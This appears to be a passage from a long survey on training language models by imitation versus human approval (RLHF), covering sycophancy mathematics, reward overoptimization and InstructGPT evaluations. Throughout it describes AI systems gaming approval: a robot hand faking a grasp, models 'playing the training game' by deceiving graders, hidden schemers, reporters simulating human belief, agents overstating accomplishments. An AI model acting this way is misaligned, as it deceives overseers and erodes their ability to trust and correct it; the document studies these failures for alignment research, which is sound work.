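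RLHF has some features of both designs. The reward model scores a single answer, and the language model cannot change the labeler's mind while writing it. But reinforcement learning favours any answer the reward model overrates, and the training does not test whether people would approve of the reasoning behind it. The safety Christiano claimed for approval-directed agents therefore does not extend to RLHF. He was uneasy about defining approval through examples, as RLHF does, and would not have used such a system where the stakes were high. His most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without also creating goal-directed behaviour inside it.

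David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed MONA in a 2025 interview with Filan. The method trains a model on a person's judgment of whether each action is generally a good one. It is meant to remove the incentive for schemes that take several steps to succeed, but it does less to discourage a single action that merely looks good.

### Hubinger's case for a known optimum

Evan Hubinger preferred imitation because he could say what perfect imitation would be. He called a loss function $L$ "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that achieves the lowest possible $L$ is at least trying to do what we want. No real model reaches the optimum, but developers keep training models towards it, and a measure that worked for weak models often stops working as they do (Goodhart's law). Hubinger thought this would be much less likely if models at the optimum would at least be trying to do what we want.

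The end point of imitative amplification is HCH, which consists only of people. The end point of approval-based amplification is harder to describe. Hubinger works it out as a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to maximize the approval of a person who can consult the next model down. To trust this tree, one would have to know how all its models behave, and a model that seeks approval may get it by fooling the person above it. Approval can be turned back into imitation if people write their own answers first and then rate how close the model's answers are to theirs. Hubinger doubted this would work well, because reading the model's answer may change what people think.

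He also saw advantages in training models on approval. People often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced, so an approval-trained model may contribute ideas that no member of an HCH tree would have had. But it may also offer worthless ideas that sound convincing. Hubinger warned that if those ideas take a long time to fail, approval training might at first look much better than it is.

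The claim that the optimum is safe depends on who is being imitated. Developers choose and instruct the people in HCH, but not the people who wrote GPT-3's training text. The argument therefore supports imitating careful demonstrators, as in the first stage of InstructGPT, much more than it supports base models.

### Replies, and the move towards approval

Some readers denied that HCH was safe. One pointed out that human society is also made up of people, yet does things that no intelligent individual would decide to do. William Saunders had described how a misleading argument or a threat might corrupt one node and then spread from it to others. Hubinger thought that a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than harmful.

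Saunders agreed that imitation seemed safer for problems that a tree of people could solve without a search for the answer they would most approve of, but he doubted that many problems could be solved that way. For example, people may not be able to find better ways of splitting up questions than the ones they already use. He suggested using imitation as far as possible and approval for the rest, with restrictions such as letting a model answer only with quotations from human-written text.

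Wei Dai, another participant, reported an email exchange from 2019 about why Christiano and Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments with trees of people, had moved from imitation towards approval. By his account they had three reasons:

- Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought that approval-based amplification could also have a safe optimum. Dai did not understand why, and Saunders still owed him a fuller argument.
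- Christiano saw a serious problem once the person with AI help could do things that the model in training could not. Approximating that pair as closely as possible would then give poor results unless researchers had a sophisticated definition of "close".
- Saunders found approval easier to study in experiments with people.

Christiano's reason is the block-stacking problem again, with an assisted person as the demonstrator and the model as the clumsy robot. Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers until the model could learn from them, as a teacher does for a child, but nobody replied to this point. Experiments could test his suggestion. If models learn well from simplified demonstrations and still improve with each round, the case for abandoning imitation would be much weaker.

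### The robot hand and the hired adults

The standard example of a system winning people's approval without doing its task comes from the project that made RLHF practical. DeepMind and OpenAI trained simulated robots from people's judgments, and about 900 judgments were enough to teach a backflip (DeepMind, 2017). In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

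The robot could do this without any concept of a human observer. People rewarded what looked like a grasp, and from that camera position a well-placed hand looked like one. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the case to support the claim that RLHF "does whatever it has learned makes you hit the 'approve' button". The example shows that approval can reward a false appearance, but the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. The larger claim holds only if graders will eventually face errors they can't see and have no similar aid for detecting them.

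Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, considers what happens when the grader is much less able than the system. She compares this to an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune and must hire an adult to run a company and take a parent's place. In the retelling in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, the child gets no résumés or references and has to rely on a work trial or an interview. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help. Others are "sycophants" who want to please the child in the short run, even if that harms the child, or "schemers" who want the money and power for themselves. All three types may do equally well in any trial the child can devise.

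The analogy leaves out that developers, unlike the child, shape the applicants during training and can examine them while they are still weak. Much therefore depends on which motives training tends to produce, which the analogy doesn't show. It does predict that sycophants' work should be good where the grader can check it and worse where the grader cannot. If tuned models do equally well in both cases, Cotra's worry about sycophants loses most of its support.

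In a 2022 essay, Cotra described how human feedback could teach a model to deceive people. She imagined a company using it to train one very capable model on a wide range of computer tasks. Because human graders make systematic mistakes, they sometimes give a higher reward to a false answer they believe than to a true one, and a model that understands the graders can get more reward by giving the false answer. When graders catch and penalize a deception, the model may learn to stop deceiving people, or it may learn only to avoid the kinds of deception they catch. Cotra called the resulting behaviour "playing the training game".

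Cotra's argument concerns what would happen if developers took no specific countermeasures, so better grading is a remedy for the problem, not evidence against it. A capable model would be evidence against her argument if it passed up rewards it could get by exploiting a known weakness in its graders, even though nobody had trained it to leave that weakness alone.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report that Christiano and Cotra wrote with Mark Xu in 2021, gives an example that needs no reinforcement learning. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One network, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the cameras will record. People choose actions whose predicted footage looks good, but the footage would also look good if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

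To predict the footage well, the network may have to represent what happens in the room, including the theft. The researchers therefore want a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on cases in which people know the answer. Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while a human simulator works out and reports what a person who saw the footage would believe.

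| What happens | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Present | "Present" | "Present" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it and puts up a picture | Gone | "Gone" | "Present" |

The reporters differ only in the last case. If people label that case from the footage, they will label it "present", and training will penalize the direct translator for answering correctly. If they leave it out, the training data will not favor either reporter.

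The human simulator gives the answer it predicts a judge would give, much as a base model gives the answer it predicts an author would give. Ordinary supervised training on people's answers is enough to produce a human simulator, so switching from training for approval back to training for imitation would not prevent it.

The argument assumes that modeling people's beliefs is at least as easy for a network as reporting its own. Nobody knew in 2021 whether this was true, and the report's goal was a training method that would work in the worst case. Researchers can study the ordinary case by training a reporter on labels that are wrong in some situations, then comparing its answers in those situations with the withheld correct answers.

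### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and critics later held that work partly responsible for the rush that followed ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he accepted much of the case against the method. He had expected since 2015 that simple versions would have problems, because people find it hard to evaluate consequences and because a system might behave well until it could do irreparable harm. But he defended the research as a first step. He argued that amplification and debate also involve learning from expensive human judgments, and that few people would fund or believe in fixes for RLHF's faults if nobody had built it and observed those faults.

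Some critics said RLHF hides problems because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad but leaves behaviour that is bad but looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately train a model with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results, which makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. This is a good answer when a stronger overseer exists, though it helps less with questions that no available expert can judge.

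He thought the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation was "probably false" for models of equal usefulness, though he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that only experiments could settle the question. The condition of equal usefulness matters a great deal because, if an imitator has to be much larger to be as useful, its greater ability may offset some of the safety of imitation. An experiment that matched the two for usefulness and found more deception in the RLHF model would be evidence against his view.

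In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought the gain from text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, to text-davinci-003 was modest, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues. If he is right, RLHF deserves less blame, but developers in 2022 could also have stayed with imitation without losing much. He expected RLHF to become more important over time.

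### What pure imitation would have kept safe

The strongest claim for imitation is that it is unlikely to cause human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would accept its extinction. An AI that took control and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and advanced imitators should be good ones. Systems that plan over long periods to maximize a reward lack this safeguard, because developers train them to be as competent as possible.

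Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. In most of them, something inside the imitator takes it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a model able to simulate human planning must contain something able to plan, which could discover that control over people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subroutine which works out a plan, such as sending certain emails, only writes that plan into the computer's memory, and that nothing in the argument explains why any part of the system would carry it out. They also consider a story by Gwern in which a model comes to believe that it is a superintelligent AI in fiction. They point out that a human author could describe such a character's victory but could not devise a plan that would work in the real world, so a model imitating the author could not either.

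Hubinger and others suggested that a network might contain an agent that has its own goals and imitates people only during training. Cohen and Hutter object that throughout training this agent would only approve the output of whatever part of the network computes the human answer. This adds no accuracy, so training should put the agent's parameters to better use. They admit that this is not a "knockdown argument", because it depends on how engineers build the network.

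The safety argument depends on the quality of the imitation, which *Against mimicry* questions. The robot in that essay is harmless, as it only knocks over blocks. But next-token training penalizes a model heavily for ruling out text that people do write and only lightly for giving a little probability to text they never would, so it discourages inhuman behaviour without excluding it. An imitator is also only as safe as its examples, so a model trained to reproduce the output of a system that reinforcement learning has made ruthless may be ruthless too.

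Even if the argument succeeds, it addresses only the risk of human extinction. A model that perfectly imitated a travel forum would not threaten humanity, but it would still repeat the wrong fares that people post there.

### Predicting people without being like them

Yudkowsky raised a different doubt in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply primes, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor each number, which is far harder. So the training task keeps rewarding improvement even after a model matches the ability of the people who wrote the text.

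GPT models also learn to predict human errors, but someone who can predict a person's errors need not be prone to them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who guesses which errors a character would make and "plays" them. If he is right, the Codex model that wrote bugs after buggy examples was imitating a programmer who makes mistakes, and its human manner is weak evidence of how it thinks.

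Readers of the essay objected that he took this too far, since training a system to predict does not establish that it is best described as a predictor, just as the pressure of natural selection does not establish what people want. Some also rejected the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", because being human has no fixed standard of success to compare it with. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors of their next sensation at the level of description where AI is a predictor of text. These objections do not refute the narrower claim that prediction can reward abilities beyond those of humans.

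Yudkowsky says that a model with human behaviour may work in an alien way, while Cohen and Hutter say that the human behaviour makes it safe. These claims are largely about different things, but they conflict when the training text no longer constrains the model's behaviour, for instance in a situation unlike any in its training. The image of the actress is more hopeful for ordinary assistants, because a model that knows which answers are mistakes could give better ones if it were trained to. Evidence that models represent the truth while writing a common falsehood would support Yudkowsky's picture, and evidence that they represent only the falsehood would count against it.

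### A fault for each training signal

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed that each of the training signals developers now combine produces its own kind of misbehaviour:

| Training signal | Fault Byrnes expects | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Any human vice, such as spite or jealousy | Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 |
| Human approval, through RLHF or DPO | Flattery | GPT-4o |
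| Automatic checker | Ruthless pursuit of the literal target | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Approval from another model | Trickery on tasks too hard for the judge | Agents that overstate what they have accomplished |

He expects a signal's fault to show up more as developers use more of that signal. A model may also learn to predict which kind of grader is scoring it and behave differently with each.

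Commenters questioned how Byrnes divided his categories. One asked why human and AI judges should have separate rows, when a model can manipulate either to get a better score and human graders often follow the same written criteria as AI judges. Byrnes answered that what wins over a person only partly overlaps with what wins over a model. He had also suggested separating approval that aims at good conduct from approval that aims at better performance, but conceded that this distinction was blurry too. Another reader doubted that imitation could explain the Bing chatbot's behavior, since other models of the time had learned from similar text and behaved much better. A third saw human vices as a baseline to which other faults are added, because every language model begins with imitation.

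The scheme is easiest to apply when a model learns from one signal at a time, but commercial models rarely do. Even text-davinci-002 learned partly from answers that labelers selected, so any flattery in it could come from either signal. A fair test would start from one base model, change a single signal and measure all four faults. If models trained only on human-written examples flattered users as much as RLHF models did, the second row of the table would be wrong.

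One reader asked whether imitation was by far the least frightening of the four signals. Byrnes thought that reasonable, but replied that models trained only by imitation were less capable, and that AI companies had added the other signals for that reason.

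## What the mathematics says about optimizing for approval

Byrnes expects training on human approval to produce flattery. In an idealized form of RLHF, the scores and the KL penalty together determine exactly how often the best possible model would give each answer, so one can calculate when training would produce flattery. The calculation shows that RLHF can make a model agree with its user more or less than before, depending on what labelers prefer and how the model behaved at the start.

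### The ideal solution

Without its term for ordinary text, InstructGPT's objective is the average score $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the model in training, $\pi$, from the starting model, $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$, the model that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

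$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first part is the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the smallest divergence. The divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, which is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score.

Suppose the starting model gives only the four answers from the Lisbon flight example, with the probabilities shown, and each answer has its final score from that example.

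| Answer | Score | Starting model | Ideal model, $\beta=1$ | Ideal model, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cannot look up fares, gives a typical range | 1.3 | 10% | 24% | 98% |
| B: one exact fare from memory | 0.8 | 30% | 43% | 2% |
| C: does not know | 0.4 | 20% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| D: further questions | −0.6 | 40% | 14% | under 0.1% |

With the heavier penalty, the answer that gives a fare from memory becomes more common, because it scores better than most of what the starting model writes. The honest answer displaces it only when the penalty is lighter. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, so in this idealized picture RLHF only selects among answers the model could already produce.

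### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits some new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. If $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of the probability that a grader approves of an answer, then $\pi^*$ is exactly the starting model's distribution over answers, given that the grader approves.

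This makes the KL penalty more than a safety margin. Without it, the optimal model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the scores perfectly captured what people want. Researchers had already seen models for translation, summarization and dialogue lose fluency and variety in this way. Other methods move a model towards a chosen distribution without reinforcement learning and do about as well as RLHF. Korbak and colleagues concluded that RLHF succeeds because it approximates such a distribution, and that maximizing reward is incidental.

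Their account also separates two possible failures. The target distribution may be bad because graders prefer the wrong answers, or training may fail to reach a good target. A better training algorithm would fix only the second.

### A predictor that expects approval

If the tuned model is an updated version of the starting model, it may still be a predictor of text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Under this hypothesis, the tuned model predicts as the base model does, but under a condition that training has built in, much as a prompt would supply one. They considered the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

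If the hypothesis is true, a model trained with RLHF still imitates an author, but one whose answers graders like rather than an anonymous forum user. Several different authors fit that description. A model trained to be helpful might predict a very helpful AI, or an AI that pretends to be helpful. If people reward images for beauty, the model might aim at beauty, or it might predict a sycophantic human who wants the rater's approval. When both earn the same reward, training does not favor either. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking people to estimate the probability that an output has a specific property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward, so that developers at least know what condition they are setting.

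They also described two ways the hypothesis could be false. A model that predicts a helpful agent must contain a part that computes what that agent would do. Training might keep that part, let it determine the output directly, and discard the rest of the predictor. Alternatively, the condition may be so complicated that a network can more easily encode an agent with a simple goal of its own, which works out in each case what will earn reward. A KL penalty and continued training on ordinary text should both make these outcomes less likely, and InstructGPT's training included both.

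### Where the Bayesian reading breaks down

The formula describes a model that can represent any distribution and has been trained until it can't improve further. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, this ideal model would give answer A about 24 billion times as often as answer B, so the prior would hardly matter and the model would in effect have one answer to each prompt. The formula is therefore better at showing the direction of training than its endpoint. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to maximizing average reward itself, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

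In practice the penalty may matter less than the Bayesian account implies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the penalty and found that it worked like stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this could depend on their settings. Hubinger and colleagues did not think the proof covers early stopping, but they read the result as a sign that the difference may not matter much. Korbak and colleagues themselves noted that they could not explain why, during RLHF, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

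### When agreement rises

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the reweighting formula to prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Each answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of InstructGPT's, so a larger value moves the model further from its starting point instead of holding it closer. Here $k = 1/\beta$, with InstructGPT's $\beta$, is the optimization pressure, so InstructGPT's setting of $\beta = 0.02$ gives $k = 50$.

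Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big(A(y),\, e^{k\,r(y)}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when, among the answers the starting model gives, those that agree tend to have larger exponentiated scores. Since $Z$ is always positive, RLHF increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when this covariance is positive. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the tuned model agrees with probability

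$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{k\,r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers.

Under weak pressure, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the direction depends only on which group has the higher average score. The gap between the two averages comes from the labelers' preferences. A standard reward model sets the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds of the labelers' preference, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the share who prefer one answer to the other. The gap is therefore the average of these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. This holds exactly when a single score per answer can account for all the labelers' choices. Otherwise, the labelers' bias guarantees a gap in the same direction only if it exceeds a margin that depends on the reward model's error.

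If labelers prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the log-odds are $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. For simplicity, we assume that every agreeing answer scores 0.20 higher than every correcting one.

| Starting rate of agreement | Pressure 1 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |

At pressure 10, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, in both rows. A model that almost always corrects the user has little agreement to amplify, so supervised training on good corrections should give some protection before reinforcement learning begins. At InstructGPT's pressure of 50, however, the factor would be about 22,000, and even the model that started at 1% would agree more than 99% of the time if its training reached the ideal solution.

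Optimizing for approval can reduce agreement even when labelers usually prefer it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, yet the average log-odds are −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Very weak pressure would therefore reduce agreement. By pressure 1, agreement would rise, because reweighting has mostly removed the bad answers and kept the persuasive ones. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which agreement rises under weak pressure but falls under strong pressure because a few corrections have extremely high scores.

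Labelers may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on grades from the people who asked the questions than on grades from independent graders. Researchers could test this by having both groups grade the same answers to the same questions.

### Best-of-N and a penalty on agreement

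A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by drawing $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N. Here the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big(A(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. As in RLHF, agreement rises if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top, and a larger $N$ gives more weight to the very top. Only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, by however little, the chosen answer agrees whenever at least one of the $N$ does. A model that agrees 30% of the time then agrees 76% of the time with $N=4$, and one that starts at 1% reaches 4%. This result describes the procedure exactly, while the RLHF formula describes an end point that training only approaches.

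To stop RLHF from raising agreement, Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The amount is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, a value of 0.20 returns the tuned model to its starting agreement rate of 30%. Of all models that agree no more than the starting model does, the resulting one is provably the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF model, so it loses as little as possible of what the model learned through RLHF.

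The penalty prevents an increase but doesn't reduce the 30%. If the starting model agreed with false beliefs because people on the web often do, it still will. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know during training which beliefs are false, since otherwise the penalty would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. A model trained with this penalty may learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

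### A test with open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's doubtful hint or challenge to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks if muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to support the user in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

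On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, and this share was similar for all three reward models regardless of size. The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ to a separate model that had only supervised training. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the supervised one, but this comparison does not show that the measured bias was the cause.

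The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism because the effect runs in both directions, as predicted. The figure of 30–40% is less certain. The instruction to support the user may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for style. All three reward models are small by commercial standards. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and the researchers did not test their penalty. Despite its title, the paper does not show that RLHF always causes flattery. The reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also interprets the results as showing that the direction depends on bias in the comparisons.

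### Overoptimization

So far we have assumed that the reward model reproduces the labelers' preferences faithfully. A real one learns from limited data, so strong optimization also finds answers that it overrates by mistake. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 without paying for large numbers of human judgments. They used InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

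The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. For best-of-N the peak comes at $d = a/2b$, and all the gain is gone when $d$ reaches twice that value, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this curve from data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $N=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a proxy almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but did not exploit the proxy more.

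DPO and similar methods are also subject to overoptimization. Using GPT-4 to judge quality, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when scores contain errors. The answer depends on how rare the largest errors are. If very large errors are not too rare, a model could, once in 100,000 prompts, give an answer that is overrated by a million points. This would raise its average score by 10 but leave the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged, so the penalty would be tiny and users would gain nothing. Keeping only answers above a high score fails in the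 same way, which is a problem for conditioning a predictor on high reward. If large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty does improve the results. Kwa and colleagues found that large errors mostly appeared to be rare enough in the two open reward models they examined, but they thought it unlikely that real errors are unrelated to quality.

The newest work adds the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that is roughly proportional to

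$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Beyond about $\log M$, extra divergence brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Data helps very slowly: in the idealized formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted this pattern closely, both for best-of-N and for direct reweighting of sampled answers by their exponentiated scores. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root.

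In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad and colleagues, a model stands in for the human judge, and success means a high score from that model. More comparisons bring the proxy closer to the judge's preferences, including any preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and still find that agreement can rise, so a developer cannot remove this kind of sycophancy by collecting more judgments from equally biased labelers.

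## Comparisons of the same model before and after training

OpenAI could check the effects of training directly because it still had the GPT-3 models it had used to build InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the same prompts, from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and asked labelers which answers they preferred.

### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Plain GPT-3 is easy to outperform because it often responds to a request with more requests. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-3 with a prefix, which is text placed before each prompt to get the model to follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for prefixes, and they kept the one with the highest reward model score. Labelers still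 preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points).

A good prefix nearly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%. Skilled users could have got some of the benefit of training through prompting alone, but apparently not most of it. Supervised training on labelers' answers did better than the prefix, and reinforcement learning did better still. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a prefix.

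Customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The researchers also hired a second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of the forty or so people who trained it.

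Labelers also checked for invented content on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is better evidence of truthfulness than the preference ratings, because the labelers could check each statement against the prompt.

### GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0

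To test whether any training on instructions would produce InstructGPT's advantage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's datasets, and did the same with T0's. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a prefix, but worse than the version of InstructGPT that had only supervised training. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

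One reason was that academic datasets contained easily scored tasks, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. The researchers added that it is also hard to make such datasets as varied as what real users type. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's score from the reward model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

The comparison shows the effect of data more than that of reinforcement learning. The supervised version of InstructGPT learned by imitation, as the FLAN and T0 models did, and beat both after training on fewer than 13,000 prompts. Example answers to the right kinds of request helped far more than a larger number of unsuitable examples. The test somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because OpenAI had instructed the labelers who judged the outputs, and the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

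### Abilities that GPT-3 already had

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had but that users found hard to reach through prompts. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning was too small a part of the total training to teach the model much that was new.

In one example published by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options and InstructGPT gave an explanation, although it was not quite right. GPT-3 did answer the code question on about half of its attempts, so it already had some of the ability. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English and very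 little of it concerned code, which suggests that the model had learned something general about carrying out requests. However, it answered a similar request in Swedish mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often the effect occurred.

Training also made the model more responsive to harmful requests. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The difference disappeared without that instruction, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. When a user asked how to shoplift, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, while InstructGPT gave tips. So the training did more to make the model follow instructions than to make it avoid harmful output without being told to.

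Some abilities got worse. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With continued training on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

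The right-hand column shows the released recipe, whose $\gamma$ term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text. In experiments with the smallest model, the researchers instead tried a heavier KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the starting model. Even at 100 times its usual weight, the penalty did not restore the lost reading scores, so continued training on ordinary text must have helped in some other way.

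### Imitative falsehoods

If a model gives false answers because people often write them, better imitation should make it less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark to test this. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood under the text the model was trained on, such as GPT-3's claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack. GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is actually 152,643, doesn't qualify because people do not usually write that number. Larger models should make fewer arithmetic errors but repeat popular misconceptions more often.

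The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false. Because this makes "No comment" a true answer, the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative.

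| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
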